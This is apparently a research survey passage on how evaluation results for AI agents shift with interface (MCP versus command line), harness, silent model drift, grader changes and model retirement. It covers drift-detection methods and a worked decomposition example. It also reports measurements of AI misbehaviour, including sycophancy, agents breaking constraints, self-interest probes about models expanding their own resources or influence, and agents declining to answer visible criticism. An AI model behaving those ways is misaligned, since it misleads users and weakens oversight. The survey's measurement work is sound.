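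The MCP and command-line interfaces each had 3 failures in 19 runs. The main outcome was the number of tokens used (the units of text that a model processes). In 13 pairs of runs with the same harness and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Across repeated runs of an identical configuration, the highest token count was typically 1.5 times the lowest, and in one case 5.4 times. Most of the 13 ratios are too close to 1 to distinguish from this variation.

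The differences between harnesses were much larger. With only the command line available, the median completed run used 14,660 tokens under pi and 410,797 under Claude Code, a factor of 28. Those medians cover different models, so a comparison within a single model is fairer. Qwen3.6-27B, also with only the command line, used 17,416 tokens under Tau and 306,490 under qwen-code, a factor of 18.

In the paper, Qwen3.6-27B used 139 times as many tokens under Codex with MCP as under Tau with the command line. The researchers attribute this to the harness, but the comparison changes both the harness and the interface. Their table shows that Codex used 4.8 times as many tokens as Tau when both used the command line, and that switching Codex to MCP multiplied its token use by 29. In this case the interface contributed more than the harness, although each figure comes from a single run.

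### Checking which interface the agent used

An agent may not use the interface it is given. In an earlier experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached a working MCP server in 21 runs but let the agents access the repository in other ways too. Six runs used only the MCP tools, six used only the shell, six used both and three called no tools. Telling the agents in the prompt which interface to use made little difference.

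The researchers then separated the credentials. In the MCP runs, the server had its own login and the shell had none, so GitHub's command-line program would fail visibly if an agent tried it. The command-line runs had no MCP server. All 25 command-line runs with a record of tool calls used only the command line. The MCP runs improved, but of the 17 with a record, 11 used only MCP tools, 4 mixed in other tools and 2 never called an MCP tool.

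The comparison would be biased if researchers didn't check that each agent used the interface it was assigned. If an agent does the whole job in the shell, with an MCP catalogue unused in its context, a cheap shell run is counted as an MCP run. Discarding such runs afterwards introduces another bias, because an agent may turn to the shell when an MCP call has failed. Blocking the alternative route beforehand avoids both problems, but it also removes a fallback that a real user's agent would have.

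A credential error can also look like an interface effect. In one configuration, a typing error sent the MCP server the name of a login variable instead of the login itself, and GitHub refused every request. The cost and completion score looked normal, and the error was visible only in the agent's closing message. Before the researchers fixed it, failed runs appeared to account for over 40% of spending on MCP. The corrected figure was 12.9%.

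### Identical operations, different presentation

A difference remains even when the credentials are separate, because GitHub's MCP server and its command-line program are different software. In *MCP vs. CLI*, Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by generating a command from each MCP tool, so both interfaces ran the same operation on the same server. They tested agents on 50 long office-style tasks in two simulated businesses, with at least four runs of each task on each interface.

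For Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the better interface depended on the task. In the business with more than 30,000 records, it completed 17.7% of tasks with the command line and 8.5% with MCP. In the smaller business, with about 2,000 records, it completed 7.3% with the command line and 11.8% with MCP. An equal mix of the two would have shown an average gain of about 2 points for the command line, hiding the larger gain in one business and the loss in the other.

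The newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well with either interface. Tests of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off suggest why. With reasoning off, moving from MCP to the command line cut the rate of badly constructed queries from 36% to 23%. With reasoning on, the rate under MCP was already 16%, which left fewer errors for a better interface to prevent.

The operations were identical, but MCP gave the model the tool descriptions, while the command-line agent had to look up the commands. This difference probably explains some of the extra steps in the command-line runs. It may also explain why agents that had both interfaces almost always chose MCP here, whereas many of the GitHub agents had preferred a familiar shell.

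The cost results show why an interface effect may have no single value. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code cost $2.84 per run with MCP and $3.52 with the command line. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Agents SDK cost $3.51 with MCP and $2.11 with the command line. Hou and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the harnesses handle long outputs, which Claude Code saves to files and the Agents SDK resends to the model on later calls. If they are right, the cost of an interface depends on how the architecture manages memory. However, the model changed along with the harness, so these runs can't show which of the two caused the reversal.

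*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) examined smaller changes in presentation. Three models tried to fix 65 software bugs, making ten attempts at each bug with each of six sets of tools, for 11,700 runs in total. All six sets allowed roughly the same actions as a shell. The researchers call what they varied "tool architecture", but much of it is interface in the sense used here. One set did change the architecture, by adding a sub-agent that searched the code in response to plain-language requests.

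The share of bugs fixed was similar across the six sets for each model. The differences appeared elsewhere:

- Adding simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files made success more consistent. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. With 30 attempts per bug instead of ten, the rise was from 2.7% to 8.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was from 25.2% to 28.3%.
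- The search sub-agent led models to look at a wider range of files, but their final fixes were hardly more varied.
- Letting the model write Python programs instead of issuing separate commands reduced steps by 41.6% and tokens by 56.3%. However, Qwen3Coder-30B's chance of nine successes in a row fell to 0.2%.

The consistency gain may come from fewer mistakes in edits and commands. With only a shell, Qwen3Coder-30B averaged 1.64 faulty edits and 0.96 malformed commands per run. With the simple tools, these fell to 0.19 and 0.01. The other two models rarely made such mistakes, even with only a shell.

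### Why the estimates disagree

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found only small harness effects for two of three models. They ran three open-weight models under three harnesses on 642 repaired software tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

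The harness accounted for 0.29% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.65% and the interaction between them for 0.36%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness explained more of the variation than the model, 2.9% compared with 0.8%, on tau-bench, which tests how agents use tools while talking to a simulated customer. Switching between the benchmark's four harnesses changed one model's success rate by as much as 0.267 and altered the ranking of the three models.

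Chance could explain much of the tau-bench result. Each combination had 15 tasks and one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If all four harnesses had a true success rate of 50% on every task, the best and worst would still differ by about 0.27 on average in a test this small. Zhang and colleagues report that the differences were not statistically significant. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 estimates are far more precise, but two of the models solved about 96% of the tasks, so a better harness could add at most about four points to their scores. Scores on the original SWE-bench Pro had much more room to rise, which is consistent with the gap of almost 10 points between two harnesses for Opus 4.5 there.

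An effect can also matter in practice while explaining little of the variation. In Gringras's experiment, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation, even though map-reduce added about one unsafe answer in every 14. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation comes from the questions and from chance.

The task also matters because harnesses differ in how much of the work they do. Zhang and colleagues showed this with their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source. The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and the submitted data were identical and perfect for all seven models. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. The test used only five variants of one task, but differences that large are unlikely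 to be due to chance.

Weaker models are generally more sensitive to how a harness presents its tools. Inkling, the weakest of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, had the largest spread, and Qwen3Coder-30B gained most from simple editing tools. In the phone study, ready-made tools for common Android operations helped weaker models substantially but gave stronger ones no consistent benefit. That study's headline success rates on AndroidWorld ranged from 55% to 72% across the command-line agents, but they can't be used to measure the size of the harness effect because each agent used a different model.

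Capability helps much less when the architecture withholds information. A strong model can adapt to an awkward command format, but a worker cannot consider answer options it is not given. Opus 4.6 had the second-highest safety score through the direct API, yet map-reduce lowered its score by 15.5 points, the largest drop of any model.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. Kimi K3's success rate varied by less than 2 points between harnesses, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent. Scoring rules can also change the conclusions. Gringras found that classifying refusals by keywords instead of with a language-model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

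None of the experiments on MCP, command lines or coding tools measured flattery, refusals or broken constraints, so they offer little guidance on how the interface affects those behaviours. The closest evidence is Gringras's comparison of question formats, in which GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions (57.1% vs 42.1%) but less often on open-ended ones (60.0% vs 75.0%). The grading method changed along with the format, so this reversal cannot be attributed to the interface alone.

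## How does behaviour drift while the model's name stays the same?

Behaviour measured under one model name can change because the provider points an alias at a new snapshot or alters the servers and software that run the model, because someone edits the harness, or because the investigator's grader or parser changes. Any of these changes can look like a model getting better or worse, but only repointing the alias necessarily involves a new snapshot.

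Suppose the tasks and the interface stay fixed between two dates. If the effects simply add up, then

change in score = snapshot change + serving change + harness change + grader change + run-to-run variation.

Measurements on two dates give only the total change. To find its cause, an investigator needs another observation where some of these terms are known to be zero.

### Four sources of drift

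*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of how much a new snapshot can change a model's behaviour. The March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so its accuracy was close to the 50% it would have scored by always giving that answer.

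The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and about 4 in June, so the June snapshot had evidently stopped writing out its steps. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June one 51.0%, so most of the 33-point fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction.

The study shows how far behaviour can move when an alias passes from one snapshot to the next, as probably happened to gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October 2025. It does not show a model changing under a dated name, because the versions it compared were openly different and both available through the API. A hosting company can also redirect requests to an entirely different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from January 2026 in which Together AI redirected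 requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name by altering the serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model. For example, it might store the weights at lower precision or send requests to different machines. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Faults like this are hard to see in averages, because a bug that lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points on 16% of requests lowers the overall rate by only 8 points.

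The harness can also change without announcement. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.

Grading standards can drift as well. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer on an index of technical quality. This stricter scoring hid a real improvement. Raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for who did the scoring they rose by 0.102 a month. Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment only because the two reviewers had scored interviews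 from the same batches.

Changing the language model that grades the answers causes the same problem. An investigator who has kept the old transcripts can score them again with the new grader. The transcripts are fixed, so any systematic difference in scores comes from the grader.

### Three product changes that looked like a worse model

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork:

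| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working with no record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

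Users' experience depended on when and how they worked. Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was in effect between 10 and 16 April. The bug affected only sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so a short automated test would never trigger it. Together the changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the decline at first, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to find. The length limits had passed several weeks of testing. A 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed up only in one of a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation.

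The length limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in mid-April with Opus 4.7 a few days later was comparing two prompts as well as two models.

The Claude API was unaffected throughout, which makes it a useful control. Claude Code sends its requests to that API, so the two surfaces share the models and the serving stack. If either had deteriorated, tests through the bare API should have deteriorated too. With the same tasks and grader on both surfaces,

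change in Claude Code − change in API = harness change + run-to-run variation.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It works only if both surfaces run the same snapshots and the API test is sensitive enough to detect a decline as large as the one users noticed. Anthropic's post gives no API scores, so readers have to trust the company's internal checks. But an outside user who had been running a fixed set of tasks on both surfaces since February could have made the comparison independently.

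"Unaffected" here means that the API correctly applied the settings in each request. Claude Code sent the settings that lowered the effort level and deleted old reasoning, and a developer who sent the same settings would probably have had the same problems. This suggests a second test, which is to add the suspect setting to bare API requests and see whether the fault appears. Anthropic did something similar with the system prompt, removing lines to measure the effect of each.

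### An effect that vanished under a dated name

The case of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is more puzzling because its dated name should refer to a fixed snapshot. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used GPT-4o as the judge in a learning experiment. An agent chose among 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each response with a baseline response, and the agent then raised the strategy's weight after a win or lowered it after a loss.

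Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones. Let *w*(V) be the strategy weights after training on visual tasks alone, and *w*(T→V) the weights after training on text tasks first. The effect is

γ = ‖*w*(T→V) − *w*(V)‖ / ‖*w*(V)‖,

which is zero only if the two sets of weights are identical. In May 2026, eight runs gave values from 0.74 to 1.74, with an average of 1.176. In June, eight runs of the same protocol all gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent update to the model.

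Liu reports a p-value below 0.0001, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. But a broken connection to the judge could produce the same p-value, and several details suggest that this happened.

The most telling detail is that the zeros are exact. The agent picks strategies at random, and each win or loss changes a weight, so even a random judge would leave the two sets of weights different. Liu's random-judge baseline had a concentration index of 0.716, where zero means that all strategies have equal weight. A GPT-4o with new or weaker preferences should have produced a different value of γ, perhaps a smaller one, but eight exact zeros would be very unlikely. The formula would give zeros if no usable verdicts had arrived and the weights had never moved.

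Another set of GPT-4o results in the study had a concentration index and accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded it as a data artifact. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, γ was zero in 97% of runs, although a separate test with the same judge produced clearly unequal weights.

Liu had sent the May and June requests through an intermediary called api2d. The effect also came back on 27 June, averaging 0.986, when Liu requested the same snapshot through a different intermediary, DMXAPI. Ten more runs that day, half of them with a different learning rule, averaged 1.254 and 1.007 under the two rules, with no zeros. Liu calls one of these tests an official API replication, but states in the paper's limitations section that no such replication took place.

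A silent update could still explain the results if OpenAI had reversed it within weeks, or if the intermediaries had been serving different models, which is a real possibility. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed a model identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical exam through Google's API but about 37% through all three resellers. But a substituted model would still have returned verdicts, so substitution explains the exact zeros no better than an update does.

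A little evidence also suggests that this snapshot had been stable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored it from June to December 2025 and detected no change, but their monitoring ended months before Liu's experiment.

A fault between the judge and the learning program is therefore much more likely than a silent update. The raw verdicts in the June logs could show what went wrong. If they are errors or blank responses, the model's preferences were never measured. If they are ordinary verdicts, the fault would have to be in how the program used them.

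### Learning how much a system differs from itself

Detecting drift starts with repeat runs of an unchanged system, which Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a null test. Kaplan had 40 versions and configurations of two open models each answer the same set of questions twice. The questions tested whether a model would turn down chances to expand its own resources or influence. Since nothing changed between the two samples, the true difference was zero. The measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

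Repeated runs need to cover the conditions that normally vary. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances, its results differed by up to about 3 points. Two samples taken minutes apart on one server would not show that variation, so a different result from a later run on another server could be mistaken for drift.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report drift only if the confidence interval for the change excludes zero and the change is larger than the difference between two sessions of the same configuration. The second condition is weak with only one repeat, because two sessions can agree closely by chance.

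### A fixed set of probes

The next step is to ask the same questions on every date. Kaplan's self-interest set has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A model that answers one paraphrase badly will often answer the others badly too, so Kaplan treats all six paraphrases of a question as a single unit of evidence. Counting all 180 prompts as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

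The size of the set determines how small a change it can detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable change is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's 30 questions could detect a change as small as about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, but only changes of at least 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so the test would usually miss a 10-point fall in a model's refusal rate.

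The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, so a better one would barely have helped. Most of the remaining variability came from the models' own randomness.

Kaplan also checked that the probes could detect real drift by fine-tuning the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The result depended heavily on whether reasoning was on. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is indistinguishable from zero. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. A monitoring programme can therefore miss a large change in the model if it tests only one reasoning setting. If it doesn't record the setting, it can also mistake a new default for a change in the model.

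### Comparing two dates

To compare two dates, the investigator subtracts each question's earlier score from its later one and averages the differences. Pairing the scores removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Resampling whole questions many times gives a confidence interval for the average difference.

An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that behaviour is stable, so Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. A bound of ±2 points is good evidence that little has changed, but a bound of ±15 points means the test was too small to show whether behaviour changed.

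Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level will produce between two and three a year on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 93%. Monitoring therefore needs a stricter threshold or a requirement that the change persist. For hourly monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues flagged a change only when the test statistic exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and also passed an absolute minimum.

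### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a date on which the system should not have changed. If the analysis finds an effect on that date, the cause is probably something other than the change under study, such as seasonal variation in the users.

Zhang and Esposito studied an interview agent that used models under fixed version names, so its vendor's launch of a new model on 23 April 2026 should have made no difference. They compared the two batches of interviews before the launch with the two after it, and did the same for the firm's own update of 12 April. The quality index rose by 0.02 standard deviations around the launch and by 0.20 around the firm's update.

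That contrast is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Each comparison rests on four batches. For the April update, the p-value is 0.008 if recordings within a batch are independent, but 0.29 if the calculation allows for shocks that affect a whole batch. The update and the placebo were also only 11 days apart and shared some batches. The rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 points around the update and 4.0 points around the placebo, but the overlap makes the placebo figure impossible to interpret. Two vendor launches in July could not serve as placebos because they fell too close to another update by the firm.

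A placebo date also tests only for a change on that date, and the vendor could have changed the model behind its fixed name at some other time. The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, when the firm recorded no updates. An unannounced vendor change could explain the jump, but so could an unlogged configuration change or a different mix of candidates.

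Zhang and Esposito used such unexplained movement to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. The index moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week without a logged update. The resulting uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so after about five weeks it is as large as the effect of the April update. This estimate is rough because it uses only 14 batches, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks.

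### Testing whether the model behind an API has changed

Behavioural probes are a slow and expensive way to simply detect change. Several cheaper tests compare the distribution of a model's outputs with a stored reference. In the basic form, set out in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the tester collects samples from a trusted source and from the API, then tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. If the weights are public, the tester can also run a reference copy locally. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that ranks each word the API chose by its probability in the local copy and checks whether the ranks follow the expected pattern.

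Newer methods need far less text:

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text answers | AUC 0.67 | $146 a year |
| Log-probability tracking | Word probabilities from the API | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | Text answers with randomness at its minimum | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year |
| Repeated choices | Text answers and a trusted reference endpoint | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

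AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The annual costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. The AUC figures come from tests on deliberately small changes, such as brief fine-tuning, while the repeated-choice test only had to detect that one model had been swapped for another, which is much easier.

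Log-probability tracking sends a single letter, "x", and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test averages repeated requests on each of the two dates it compares. It then shuffles the results between the dates many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the one observed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change. The method only works on endpoints that return these probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on OpenRouter did.

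The border-input method looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and an answer that used to vary becomes constant. If an unchanged model has two tied answers, three new samples will all match 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³), so testing one prompt once would give too many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore combined up to five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model.

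*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to pick from lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic favourites, so 50 answers to each of five prompts were enough to tell 16 models apart almost perfectly. The paper's 99.5% score can hide false alarms, because it averages results for 15 substituted models and one genuine model. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly rejected the genuine model 5% of the time would still score 99.7%. The false-alarm rate to plan for is therefore the 5% that the test's threshold allows.

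All these methods detect a change without identifying its cause. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly or in lowercase, the test rejected the unchanged model at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, but minor changes to its prompt or output limit still led to rejection in up to 31% of tests. On a chat product whose provider regularly edits the system prompt, such a test would often raise an alarm when the model hadn't changed. Running the test through the bare API at the same time would help show whether the change was in the product or in something the two surfaces share.

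## How do retirement, drift and a new surface combine to mislead?

Providers withdraw models so quickly that two measurements a few months apart often cover different sets of models. If the surface also changes in that time, and some of the remaining model names now point to newer snapshots, the average can move in the direction opposite to the surface's effect on every individual model.

### How quickly models disappear

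In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 biomedical abstracts, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most-used models. Of 8,931 mentions of these models, 41.6% involved one that its provider had retired by the time of publication or was due to retire within two years. In 256 cases the provider had retired the model before the paper came out, so no reader could repeat the work with the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that mention it appeared after its withdrawal.

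The share will probably rise. GPT-4o made up 14.8% of the mentions and had no retirement date yet, so the researchers counted it as surviving. They also treated open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as permanent.

A hosting service can withdraw an open-weight model even if the weights themselves are permanent. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether open-weight models identify the same rules and conditions in a prompt each time they read it. The tests ran through one commercial host from 30 May to 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked again on 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main ranking. The withdrawals came in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July. Anyone could still run the downloaded weights on other machines, but that would change the serving stack.

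Retirement also changes products whose makers had no plans to change them. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved an application off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice.

Kim's search could find only applications that somebody updated, and its search terms included error messages such as "model_not_found", so these figures don't show that 82% of applications broke. Human coders classed 40% of the late moves as repairs to a live product and most of the rest as planned changes.

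A product can therefore keep running for a time while no model is answering. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the application hid the error from its users. One breed-identification feature returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Others showed an apology, which a researcher testing for refusals could easily count as one.

A replacement model usually comes from the same provider and is typically the successor that the provider recommends. Only 8% of the moves that named a destination switched provider. Some replacements rejected the old settings, so developers had to change those too, and 8% of the code changes also altered prompts. A tester who returns to the same application may therefore find a new model, new settings and a new prompt.

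### Replacements in repeated studies

Researchers who try to repeat old work face the same substitutions. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models and appeared to provide complete code and data. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of them reproduced in full. Missing files and incompatible software caused many of the failures, but retired models were an obstacle in at least four of the 18 studies.

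Several studies had also named a model without giving its snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. For a study that reported only "GPT-4", they used gpt-4-0613. The original study had successfully translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but the best of their 15 repeat runs translated 56%. Another study had found that a prompting method improved summaries of Python and PHP code. When they repeated it with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the method did worse than the baseline in both languages.

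The researchers' setup, as well as the new snapshot, may have contributed to these reversals. The translation study did not include a ready-made environment for running the translated programs, so the researchers built one, which may have changed which translations passed. The 24-point gap in translation success could therefore come from the snapshot, the test environment or both. In the other study, the researchers had to guess how to switch the prompting method on.

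A retired model may also have been used to grade answers. *CARE-MH* (2026), a framework for evaluating mental health models, could not fully reproduce the benchmark MentalChat16K because providers had withdrawn the commercial models that originally scored the answers. Anyone who adds new answers must therefore rescore the old ones with a new grader.

### Why the survivors are not a random sample

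Providers mostly retire older models, often a whole generation at a time. This can bias the average of the remaining models, whereas random retirement would only make it noisier. According to Kim, Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026. A researcher who tested several companies' models in September 2025 could not have retested any of that generation in May 2026.

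Model generations can behave very differently. In the API tests with simulated delusional users, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 together averaged 7.3 for negative behaviour. Dropping ChatGPT-4o from the average would cut it to about 2 without making either model safer.

Popularity and rank also affect which models stay in a comparison. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The site showed new models and the top ten more often, and because daily votes were limited, many others stopped appearing without any announcement. By April 2025, 86.6% of the open-weight models had stopped appearing, while proprietary models were less affected. The models still receiving votes were therefore disproportionately new, highly ranked and proprietary.

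Sarkar's results show how much withdrawing models can change an average. The main measure was the overlap between repeated outputs, where 1 means a model found the same elements every time. The average was 0.74 for all eight models but 0.66 for the four still available in August. The two most consistent models, at 0.96 and 0.94, had both been withdrawn. The 0.96 score rests on only three prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the average falls even if no individual model changes.

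Few models may be left to compare. Sarkar later ran 11 models on a different collection of prompts, and only four of them had been in the first ranking. Those four ranked in a similar order both times, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But four models are too few to give strong evidence, because even an identical order would occur by chance one time in 24.

Retirement can also make it impossible to confirm what caused an error. Sarkar originally reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar's own program turned out to abandon any request after 60 seconds and log it as a connection failure, which would penalise models that reason at length before answering. Sarkar withdrew the claim, but the host had by then retired the models, so Sarkar could not confirm that the timeout was the cause.

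A model alias can outlast the snapshot it points to, so the names that last longest may be the ones under which model behaviour has had the most opportunity to change.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher measures how often agents break a constraint, on surface A in March and on surface B in September:

| Model | Surface A, March | Surface B, September | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
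| M1 | 30% | not available | Provider retired it |
| M2 | 20% | 18% | Provider pointed the alias at a new snapshot |
| M3 | 10% | 16% | Nothing (pinned snapshot) |
| M4 | not available | 8% | Provider released it |
| **Average** | **20%** | **14%** | |

Surface B raises every model's violation rate by 6 points, but the average rate falls by 6 points, so agents appear to behave better on B.

M3 is pinned to the same snapshot on both dates, so if the tasks, grader and serving stack also stayed the same, its rise of 6 percentage points, from 10% to 16%, comes from the surface.

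If B adds 6 points to every model, the March snapshot of M2 would have scored 26% on B. The September snapshot scored 18%, so drift between the snapshots lowered M2's rate by 8 points. M3 did not drift, so the average contribution of drift across the two models is (−8 + 0)/2 = −4 points.

M2 and M3 are the shared subset, the models measured on both surfaces. Their average rises from 15% to 17%. This 2-point rise is the sum of a surface effect of +6 points and drift of −4 points.

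The rest of the fall is the composition effect. It has two parts:

- M1 had pulled the March average up from 15% to 20%, so losing it contributes −5.
- M4 pulls the September average down from 17% to 14%, which contributes −3.

In general, with "shared" for the shared subset and "all" for every model measured on that surface,

composition effect = (A shared − A all) + (B all − B shared) = (15 − 20) + (14 − 17) = −8.

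The full account is therefore

−6 = +6 (surface) − 4 (drift) − 8 (composition).

The split between drift and composition depends on a choice of weights. M2 makes up half of the shared subset but a third of each full average. Weighting its drift by one third makes the drift term −2.7 and the composition term −9.3, while the surface effect stays at +6 and the total at −6. Both versions are valid, so anyone who publishes such a breakdown has to state the weights.

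The assumptions matter more than the weights. The same six percentages would appear if M2 had not drifted and surface B had lowered M2's rate by 2 points and raised M3's by 6, an 8-point interaction between surface and model. A changelog entry showing that the alias moved makes drift plausible but doesn't show how large it was. M1 and M4 can't be used to distinguish drift from interaction because each appears on only one surface.

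Statistical tests can make the misleading result look better supported than the correct one. With 100 independent tasks per cell, the 6-point fall in the average has a standard error of 3.0 points and is just significant at the 5% level. M3's 6-point rise has a standard error of 4.7 points and is not significant. The average is more precise because it draws on three times as many tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of the surface. Detecting M3's rise with 80% probability would take about 490 tasks on each surface.

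### Forum agents: surface, weights or size?

Real studies rarely have a record of what happened to each model. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) tried to work out which factor was behind a pattern in how agents respond to criticism on internet forums. It used about 71,000 pairs of posts and critical replies from Reddit and from Moltbook, a forum whose users are AI agents. The agent plays the author of the original post and can engage with the criticism, acknowledge it briefly or decline to respond.

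The pattern is that some agents decline more often when the criticism is visible than when it is hidden. The authors say that their earlier work had credited this to the way the agent was served. They now compared nine combinations of model and access route:

| Model | Route | Declined, visible | Declined, hidden | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Command line (Claude Code) | 51.3% | 20.0% | +31.3 |
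| Claude Opus 4.7 | API | 40.5% | 35.4% | +5.1 |
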